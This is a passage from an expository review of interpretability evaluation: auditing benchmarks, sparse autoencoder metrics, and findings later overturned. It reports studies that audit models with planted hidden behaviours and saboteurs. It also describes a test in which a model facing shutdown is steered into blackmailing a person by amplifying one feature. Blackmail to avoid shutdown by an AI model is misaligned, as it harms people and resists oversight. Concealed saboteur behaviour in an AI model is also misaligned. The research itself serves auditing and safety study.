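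All the models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses are not penalised, so the success rate does not measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, though the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

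*Pando* (2026) examined whether these games measure interpretability at all. If a model will describe its own behaviour when asked well, a tool may seem to help only because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. The paper tested this with models that gave true explanations, false ones or none. When the explanations were true, prompting matched or beat every method that used the model's internals. Gradient-based methods did better when explanations were false or missing.

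*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method also strongly affected how well four interpretability techniques could read a planted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), one tool revealed less of a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). It revealed more of a planted race bias in models that were more accurate at their task (a correlation of 0.49). In all these audits, the answer key covers only the model's behaviour, not the components that produce it.

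### Scoring explanations in words

Many interpretability methods produce a sentence, such as "this neuron responds to days of the week". In 2023 Steven Bills and others at OpenAI published an automated way to score such explanations. As in the scores that Heap and colleagues later computed for SAEs, a language model writes the description. A second model sees only that description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new excerpts. The score is the correlation between predicted activations s and real activations a:

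ρ = cov(s, a) / (σ_s σ_a)

The score is the covariance of the predicted and real activations divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is large when the two rise and fall together. A score of 1 means the predictions follow the real activations perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

An overly broad explanation can score well if the excerpts include few cases it gets wrong. Suppose a neuron activates only on "Tuesday", but the explanation says "days of the week". If all seven days are equally common and all are rare, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on ordinary text is about √(1/7), or 0.38. Bills and others usually mixed excerpts that strongly activated the neuron with random ones. Ten such excerpts might contain five Tuesdays and one other day. The correlation is then about √(5/6), or 0.91, although the explanation is wrong about six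 of the seven days.

Sentences about Wednesday would expose the error. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and others tested these explanations more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described. A correlation cannot test for a causal role because it only measures when a neuron is active.

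Networks with planted circuits allow a more direct check. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to score agents' descriptions of each component against the program the network was trained to follow. Earlier benchmarks of this kind tested only whether a method could find the components.

### Known answers and realistic networks

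Zach Furman, an interpretability researcher, describes a dilemma in building such benchmarks. Researchers who train a model realistically don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular one, the algorithm or the training method may be unrealistic. The compressed sorting network is an example of the first problem, and the small gradients in InterpBench are an example of the second.

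A co-author of InterpBench is more optimistic. He thinks that when the answer is known, researchers can concentrate on making the test network realistic enough instead of guarding against every possible source of error. With better execution, he thinks, they could improve methods by repeatedly testing them on such networks. Furman agrees that the work is valuable but does not think a rising score could replace the usual scientific checks.

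Researchers can partly measure how realistic benchmark networks are. Gupta and colleagues ran the same circuit-finding tool on compiled networks, their own networks and ordinarily trained ones, then ablated everything the tool had rejected. Their networks' accuracy followed the ordinary networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' did. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to look for a small part of each that was enough to do the task. They often found a simple program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in training, so planted programs are not always unrealistic.

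Both results come from small networks trained on narrow tasks. *Would this change your answer?* notes that it is still unclear whether a tool that helps find hidden behaviours planted in large language models will also help find those that arise naturally.

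## Sparse autoencoders: better scores without matching gains on tasks

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, a view that other researchers challenged in 2026. Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers published at least eight SAE designs and judged most of them by the same two metrics. Newer designs scored better, but when several teams tried SAEs on practical tasks in early 2025, simpler methods usually performed better.

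### The training objective and the two scores

An SAE takes a vector of activations x from one point in a network. Its encoder computes a longer vector h, whose entries researchers call latents, and its decoder uses h to rebuild x:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Each latent has its own direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those directions, weighted by the latents' values, plus a constant. In the basic design, training minimises

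L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Neither term measures whether the latents match concepts. Researchers hope that the few directions needed to rebuild each activation are the ones the network uses.

To compare designs, researchers plot two numbers against each other. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, and lower is better. The other number measures how well the network still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

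loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the network's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss. That sounds better than it is. A rise from 3.0 to 3.5 means that the network typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability, and the score is high mainly because zeroing the activations does so much damage.

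Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would need one latent for every activation that ever occurs, like a lookup table, and would explain nothing.

### How both scores can improve while a concept gets harder to read

A milder version of this problem affects real SAEs. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is the sum of three perpendicular vectors, each of length 1. One represents "starts with S", one represents "describes size", and one is specific to the word "short". A small SAE has latents for the first two only. A larger SAE has room for a third latent, which it could use in two ways.

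| SAE | Active latents on "short" | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | "Starts with S" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 2λ | active |
| Larger, one latent per direction | 3 | 0 | 3λ | active |
| Larger, one latent for the whole sum | 1 | 0 | 1.73λ | silent |

Training favours the last row because it has fewer active latents and a better reconstruction than the small SAE. Both L0 and loss recovered should therefore improve. But a researcher who uses the "starts with S" latent to find words beginning with S will now miss "short".

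Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first produced it in artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more common one, the common feature's latent failed to activate in exactly the cases where both occurred, a fifth of the times it should have been active. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

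They found the same thing in an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall). It did not activate on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The second latent's direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent activated so strongly that it contributed about as much of that direction as the first one usually did. Ablating the second latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

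Absorption differs from *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE divides one concept among several latents. One SAE, for example, had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. Both latents are easy to recognise, and researchers can detect the split by checking whether a probe improves when it uses a second latent. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a design for learning hierarchies of features, counts a split when the probe's F1 score rises by more than 0.03. Absorption is harder to notice because the original latent still looks right on most examples. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds released by others.

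Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight metrics to measure how common the conflict between scores was. As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered generally rose, and so did scores for how well a language model could describe individual latents. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of different sizes so that general concepts keep their own latents.

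At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight metrics. They were slightly worse than several other designs at reconstruction for a given L0, so someone who chose designs by the standard plot of reconstruction against L0 would have rejected them. They lost some of their advantage in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

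### Detecting harmful requests

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether that work had produced something useful. They wanted a probe that could use Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect harmful requests, including unfamiliar kinds.

The researchers first predicted that a probe limited to a few SAE latents would hold up better than an ordinary linear probe when the data changes. An ordinary probe can use every direction in the activations, including ones that happen to correlate with harmful requests in the training data. They expected the limited probe to have to rely on the concepts that matter.

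The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are text added to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The researchers also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different edits that made prompts innocent.

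They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the original kind of data and above 0.999 on the changed data. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the original kind, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the changed data, the opposite of what had been predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

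Part of the problem was that the SAEs had lost information that probes needed, mainly on unfamiliar data. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction did only 0.002 worse than one trained on the original activations when the test data was similar to the training data, but 0.048 worse when it was different.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one latent separated the two classes very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison. They acknowledge that the correction also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

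The failed prediction does not show which assumption behind it was wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE. The SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts or represented misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones. Smith and colleagues write that they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. They considered the result too weak to change their direction by itself, but other groups had found similar results on other tasks, and they gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

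### A hundred more probing tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard kinds of probe improved results. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing the probe on the test data could have made SAEs look good by luck, because there were many SAEs to try.

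With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples and made one class rare, but SAEs still brought no average gain. They also mislabeled some examples and tested on a different kind of text. In direct comparisons under these conditions, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

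One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent did not activate at all on the French phrase, and its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain why their own results differed. Their SAE probes, which used only the last token of a text, beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value across all tokens, as Anthropic had done, raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

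*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. They had wanted SAEs to win, so they are less likely to have given the baselines more care than the SAEs.

They also compared eight SAE designs released over about 14 months. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Most of these designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but little of that progress carried over to probing.

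### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model to write about it. They used two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. To steer with an SAE, they added a latent's direction to the model's activations as it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

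| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, their own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

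Difference in means uses the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept. It needed only 144 examples per concept and beat SAEs on both tasks.

The concepts came from published descriptions of the SAEs' own latents. Language models wrote these descriptions, which often covered particular words instead of broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the poor scores. When they used labelled examples to choose a latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs often had a suitable latent other than the one described. Steering did not improve, however, so a latent that detects a concept well may do little to make the model express it.

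### What the tasks revealed that reconstruction did not

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* looked back on this work. The team had initially hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable, but found that six months of improving reconstruction at a given sparsity had taught it little about whether this was possible. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent news, but nobody expected one, and the team did not know how to interpret a smaller but nonzero error. It learned far more from the probing test, which refuted its prediction about robustness.

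This benchmark tested a hypothesis, whereas benchmarks usually rank methods. The claim that SAEs find the concepts a network uses had been hard to refute because almost any reconstruction score was compatible with it. Researchers made it testable by deriving a prediction about a task unrelated to SAEs. The test needed baselines because an SAE probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would otherwise look successful even if a linear probe got 0.999 on the same data. The baseline represents the rival hypothesis that the activations already contain the information in an accessible form and the SAE adds nothing.

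These tests refuted the claim that SAEs are useful for tasks more clearly than the claim that they describe how a network works. An SAE could describe a network's concepts accurately and still make a poor classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly acknowledge that probing performance is also a proxy, though they consider it a better one than reconstruction error.

The history of SAEs is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Sparsity is a reasonable sign of interpretability, since a sum of five directions is easier to read than a sum of five hundred. But SAE training optimises sparsity directly, and absorption is one way to increase it. Researchers then also selected designs by their sparsity and reconstruction scores. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a clear case in artificial data with known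 features. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which has a more flexible encoder, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

The same law applies to tasks. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception entirely.

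Some of the metrics meant to replace reconstruction have also turned out to be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six metrics from *SAEBench*. Two of them remove the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. *Spurious correlation removal* tests whether a classifier that confused profession with gender predicts profession better once the latents for gender are removed. *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether removing one concept's latents harms only the classifier for that concept. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. If the scores were valid, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

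Random variation in the scores was also large. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE. With 50 latents removed, targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

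This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had led on five metrics, including both faulty ones. Their advantage on absorption does not depend on either faulty metric. The metrics agreed with each other moderately well when Chanin compared very different designs, so they are more trustworthy for large differences than for the small ones developers usually care about. The most reliable of the six metrics was a version of probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

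### The case for sparse autoencoders

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results are limited in what they show, because in each case the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. For a known concept, a researcher can collect examples and train a probe. An SAE is at a disadvantage to such a probe because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations.

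SAEs have done better when the researcher did not know which concept to look for. For example, researchers have used them to find which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, and which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Researchers cannot use a probe for this because they have to choose its target first.

Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the negative results had appeared, so those results cannot count as evidence for it. If the distinction is right, SAEs should also beat simple methods at discovery, but the evidence for this is mixed so far. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled, and that in another dataset AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. They could then make both discoveries with ordinary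 probes, by looking at the texts the probes responded to most strongly. In the *AuditBench* experiments, an SAE helped an agent discover that a model was sceptical of AI regulation, but the best prompting tools helped it more.

Supporters also dispute whether the steering comparison was fair. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that developers train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage that changing the activations can't easily match. They also suspected that bad descriptions had held SAEs back, so they replaced the descriptions with users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After discarding latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag for each site.

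With these labels, SAEs in Gemma-2-9B steered about as well on several of the sites as LoRA did in *AxBench*, though still not as well as prompting. This is good evidence that poor labels explain much of the original gap, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting did better with the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. They also selected the 50 best matches, so their result shows what an SAE's best latents can do, while *AxBench* sampled concepts from the whole list.

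### Predicting which features will steer a model

If descriptions are a poor guide to what a feature does, researchers need another way to choose features. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported a partial solution for features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of later layers.

When a Claude model answers "What is the color of grass?", two of the active features look almost identical. Both respond to text about green and raise the probability of words related to green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other changes nothing. The researchers then looked at which later features each one connects to, and found that the feature with no effect led mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. This suggested that this feature is about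 green in code, so they tested whether suppressing it would change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?". The answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

To test whether connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature could change the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to change the answer. They scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random ranking would average 0.5.

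| Information given about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The result in the first row is close to guessing. Researchers also usually describe SAE latents from the texts that activate them, which may help explain the low steering scores in *AxBench*. Connections improved the ranking, but it was still far from reliable. The researchers chose the ten groups because their features looked alike, so ordinary descriptions may do better elsewhere.

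### How researchers use them now

SAEs have become one tool among several. Barez and colleagues still give them a central place in their survey of the field, alongside transcoders and supervised methods. They list the known failures of SAEs, which include latents that never activate, duplicate latents, absorption, and results that vary with the random starting point. High scores for descriptions of latents are less convincing than they once were, because SAEs trained on random networks can get high scores too.

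Google DeepMind recommends using SAEs to find things in a model that nobody thought to look for, and building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. Smith and colleagues also suggest using SAEs to look for flaws in training data, even data meant for a different model from the one the SAE was trained on.

Researchers at Anthropic use features of this kind in safety audits. In one test, an AI assistant learns that a person who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to blackmail the person. The researchers had found several features related to desperation, but only one connected to later features about acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but amplifying any of the others did not.

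## Findings in larger models that later tests overturned or narrowed

Later tests have also overturned or narrowed several well-known findings about the internals of language and vision models. In most cases the original measurements still hold, but researchers dispute what they show.

### Where a model stores a fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng and others tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, stores facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They used a form of activation patching they called causal tracing. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model could no longer identify the building, and then restored one internal state at a time.

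The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over about 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and others concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

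They then built ROME, an editing method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. For example, it can make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model nearly always gave the new answer, and usually did so for reworded prompts too. This seemed to confirm that the MLP stored the fact, because changing the weights that store a fact should change the fact.

A successful edit at a layer where causal tracing finds a large effect confirms the tracing result only if edits at other layers would have failed. In 2023 Peter Hase and others checked this in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at several layers with the success of edits at those layers. Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, and the editing method ROME could change facts at layers where tracing had found very little. The choice of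 layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Replacing a fact might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and others tried other kinds, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The only edit that showed a noticeable relation to tracing was training the model to give the original answer even when noise hid the subject, which is close to repeating the tracing experiment. Even then, tracing explained only about three more percentage points of the variance.

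Tracing is still informative, and Hase and others do not claim otherwise. It shows where restoring a state helps a model when the subject has been corrupted in its input, but this can differ from where changing the weights will alter the answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can insert a new answer that the model would normally assemble elsewhere.

ROME still works as an editing method, but its success no longer supports the claim about location. The peak in the middle layers is also less certain, since Zhang and Nanda found that it largely disappears when researchers swap words instead of adding noise. Other experiments support a looser version of the claim. Later in 2023, Mor Geva and others blocked parts of the computation and found that early MLPs add many attributes to the vector at the subject's last token, and later attention heads extract the one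 needed to complete the text.

### Neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

A common way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a theme. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and others tried this on BERT with four collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, books and questions from Quora.

The sentences that most activated a neuron often had an obvious theme within one collection and a quite different but equally obvious theme in the next. A researcher who had used only one collection would have written a confident description of the neuron and had no reason to doubt it. The same thing happened with directions in activation space that the team picked at random and had no reason to associate with any concept.

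"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" found that a direction's apparent meaning can change with the collection of sentences used to study it, and traced this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection covers only a small part of written English, and its sentences occupy their own region of the activation space. The top sentences for any direction are the ones at the far edge of that region. Nearby sentences tend to be about similar things, so the edge will usually have a theme, whichever direction the researcher picked. A different collection has a different edge, which can have a different theme. People are also good at seeing patterns in ten sentences, which can make a direction seem more meaningful than it is.

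The themes were real properties of those sentences, and a description can still be useful for the kind of text it came from, but the results do not support a claim about what the neuron means in general. Bolukbasi and others recommended checking descriptions on several datasets. The same problem occurs with SAE latents. Kantamneni and colleagues' latent for "living room" did not activate on the French phrase.

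BERT's neurons may still have general meanings. A neuron with a broad but coherent function could also show different themes in different collections, and top sentences alone are not enough to distinguish it from a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Interventions should be safer evidence than the sentences that activate a direction most strongly, because they show how the network uses that direction. In subspace patching, a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If the network's answer changes as predicted, researchers naturally infer that the network stores the variable along that direction. Distributed alignment search relies on this kind of evidence.

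In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and others showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how the inference can fail. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron holds x, but nothing later uses it. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third does the work. Now take the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patch it from a run with input x′ into a run with input x. The activations become

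h = (x + (x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the patched activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The patch works perfectly without changing the only neuron that normally affects the output. It uses information from a neuron that has no effect on the output to activate one that is normally inactive.

Makelov and others found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They looked at the MLP in layer 8, between the four suppressing heads and the heads that copy a name. Patching the whole MLP's activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. But patching a single direction there, found by a search, removed 46.7% of the preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

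A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reversed the model's preference, and most of the effect remained after removing the part that later weights map to zero. The kind of direction researchers were looking for therefore does exist for the name task, though the search could also return a convincing false one.

They also offered a possible explanation for why Hase and others found that edits worked in so many layers. An edit like ROME's has nearly the same effect as patching one direction, so it can succeed through a dormant pathway in a layer that normally has little to do with the fact.

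Zhengxuan Wu and others, who had helped develop distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. They objected to the definition of an illusion, which covers any direction that combines a part that has no effect on later computation with a part that is normally dormant. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition too. In a large network, almost any learned direction will contain a little of each part. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and others had trained and evaluated the directions, but they agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

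The reply weakens the claim that such directions are easy to diagnose, but the three-neuron example remains valid. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* gives fairly reassuring evidence about how often real results depend on dormant pathways, since very few of the successful interventions it tested depended on abnormal activity in later layers.

### The name circuit under other ablations

Researchers have used Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task as the correct answer when testing several circuit-finding tools. They trust it partly because of its 87% faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues measured by replacing the heads outside the circuit with their average output.

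In 2024 Joseph Miller and others recomputed the faithfulness of this and other published circuits while varying details of the method that papers often mention only briefly. They replaced activations with zero, an average or the activation from another text. They removed either heads or single connections, and did so either at every token or only at the positions named in the circuit. The faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to these choices.

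Wang and colleagues described which heads send information to which others. Their faithfulness test removed the heads outside the circuit but kept every connection between the remaining heads, including connections missing from their circuit diagram. A high score therefore applies to a larger circuit than the one in the diagram. Removing all the unlisted connections tests the diagram itself, and is usually a harder test.

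The choice of replacement values also changes the task. Wang and colleagues' averages supply the grammatical information, so a circuit has to handle only the names, but with zeros it has to supply everything. Miller and others concluded that a faithfulness score depends on the ablation as well as the circuit, and that researchers should say which task a circuit is meant to perform before comparing its score with another's.

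The evidence that the four heads suppress the repeated name came from path patching and from watching how later heads' attention moved, not from the faithfulness score, so this result does not show that the heads do something else. Wang and colleagues had themselves reported gaps in the circuit's completeness.

Research on a larger model suggests that the mechanism is not limited to one set of sentences. In 2023 Jack Merullo and others compared the name task with a task about the colours of objects in GPT-2 medium and found that the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The colour circuit seemed to fail when heads that suppress in the name task did not do so in the colour task. When the team adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. However, the unqualified claim that the published diagram accounts for 87%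 of the behaviour has weakened.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", it will probably continue with "slow". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic proposed that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, might be the mechanism for most of this in-context learning.

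"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly early in training, as induction heads appeared. One-layer models, which cannot easily form induction heads, showed no such jump unless their architecture was changed to make induction possible. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

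Olsson and others had mostly correlational evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in large models, and they described that evidence as preliminary and indirect.

Researchers later found other heads that could explain the same ability. In 2023 Eric Todd and others averaged the outputs of certain heads over prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, and combined the averages into what they called a function vector. When they added this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task.

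In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. They ranked every head by how strongly it showed each behaviour, removed the top heads of each kind, and measured accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt. The two groups overlap, so removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads, which makes a simple comparison misleading. They therefore also removed the top heads of one kind except those that ranked highly on the other.

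Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads had comparatively little effect. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads in earlier experiments may therefore have come from heads that were both. In 2024, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova removed a small share of induction heads from Llama 3 8B and another model, and found that performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%. Their result still holds, but it does not show whether the drop came from losing the heads' induction role or their function-vector role.

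Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. One measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, which it can do partly by copying names and phrases that recur. Another is whether the model can learn a task from a few examples, such as giving opposites after seeing three pairs, which takes more than copying. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing attention heads affects the two measures differently, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

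Induction heads still have a role in the revised account. Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads through training and found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads. They suggest that induction is easier to learn and helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. That would also explain why in-context learning first appears together with induction heads. This remains a conjecture, because those heads could have learned the function-vector mechanism without learning induction first.

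### The car among the dog neurons

The most recent reversal concerns the idea that led researchers to build SAEs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, and could interpret many of its parts. For example, they traced how it combines wheels and windows to detect a car. But other neurons, called polysemantic, seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

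Their explanation was superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. If features seldom occur together, a network can store more of them than it has neurons by representing each as a combination of neurons, though this causes some interference. Their main example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover.

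In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind about it. He wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that "nothing reads that combination". Checking whether a later neuron reads the combination is a good test of the original claim. If the network stores a car in those neurons, some later neuron must combine them in a way that separates the car from the dogs. If none does, the car signal is there but the network isn't using it as hidden storage.

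*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, reports that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace the circuit and ablate its connections. The supposed dog neurons turned out to detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides. That signal contributes to recognising both cars and dogs.

The neuron for cats and cars had a similar explanation. It responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and the spray from a fireboat, and round shapes drive its activation in the opposite direction. Earlier researchers had gone wrong partly because of the usual method for visualizing what a neuron responds to, which adjusts an image to raise the neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, so the images tended to drift towards dogs and fill with fur.

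#### What happened when networks had less room

The failure of two examples would not refute superposition as a general theory, so Cammarata also tested whether a network with fewer neurons would combine unrelated features more arbitrarily, as the theory predicts. According to 高, he cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons had broader functions but were still easy to describe. For example, one neuron for curves and rings covered what ten more specialised curve detectors had done before.

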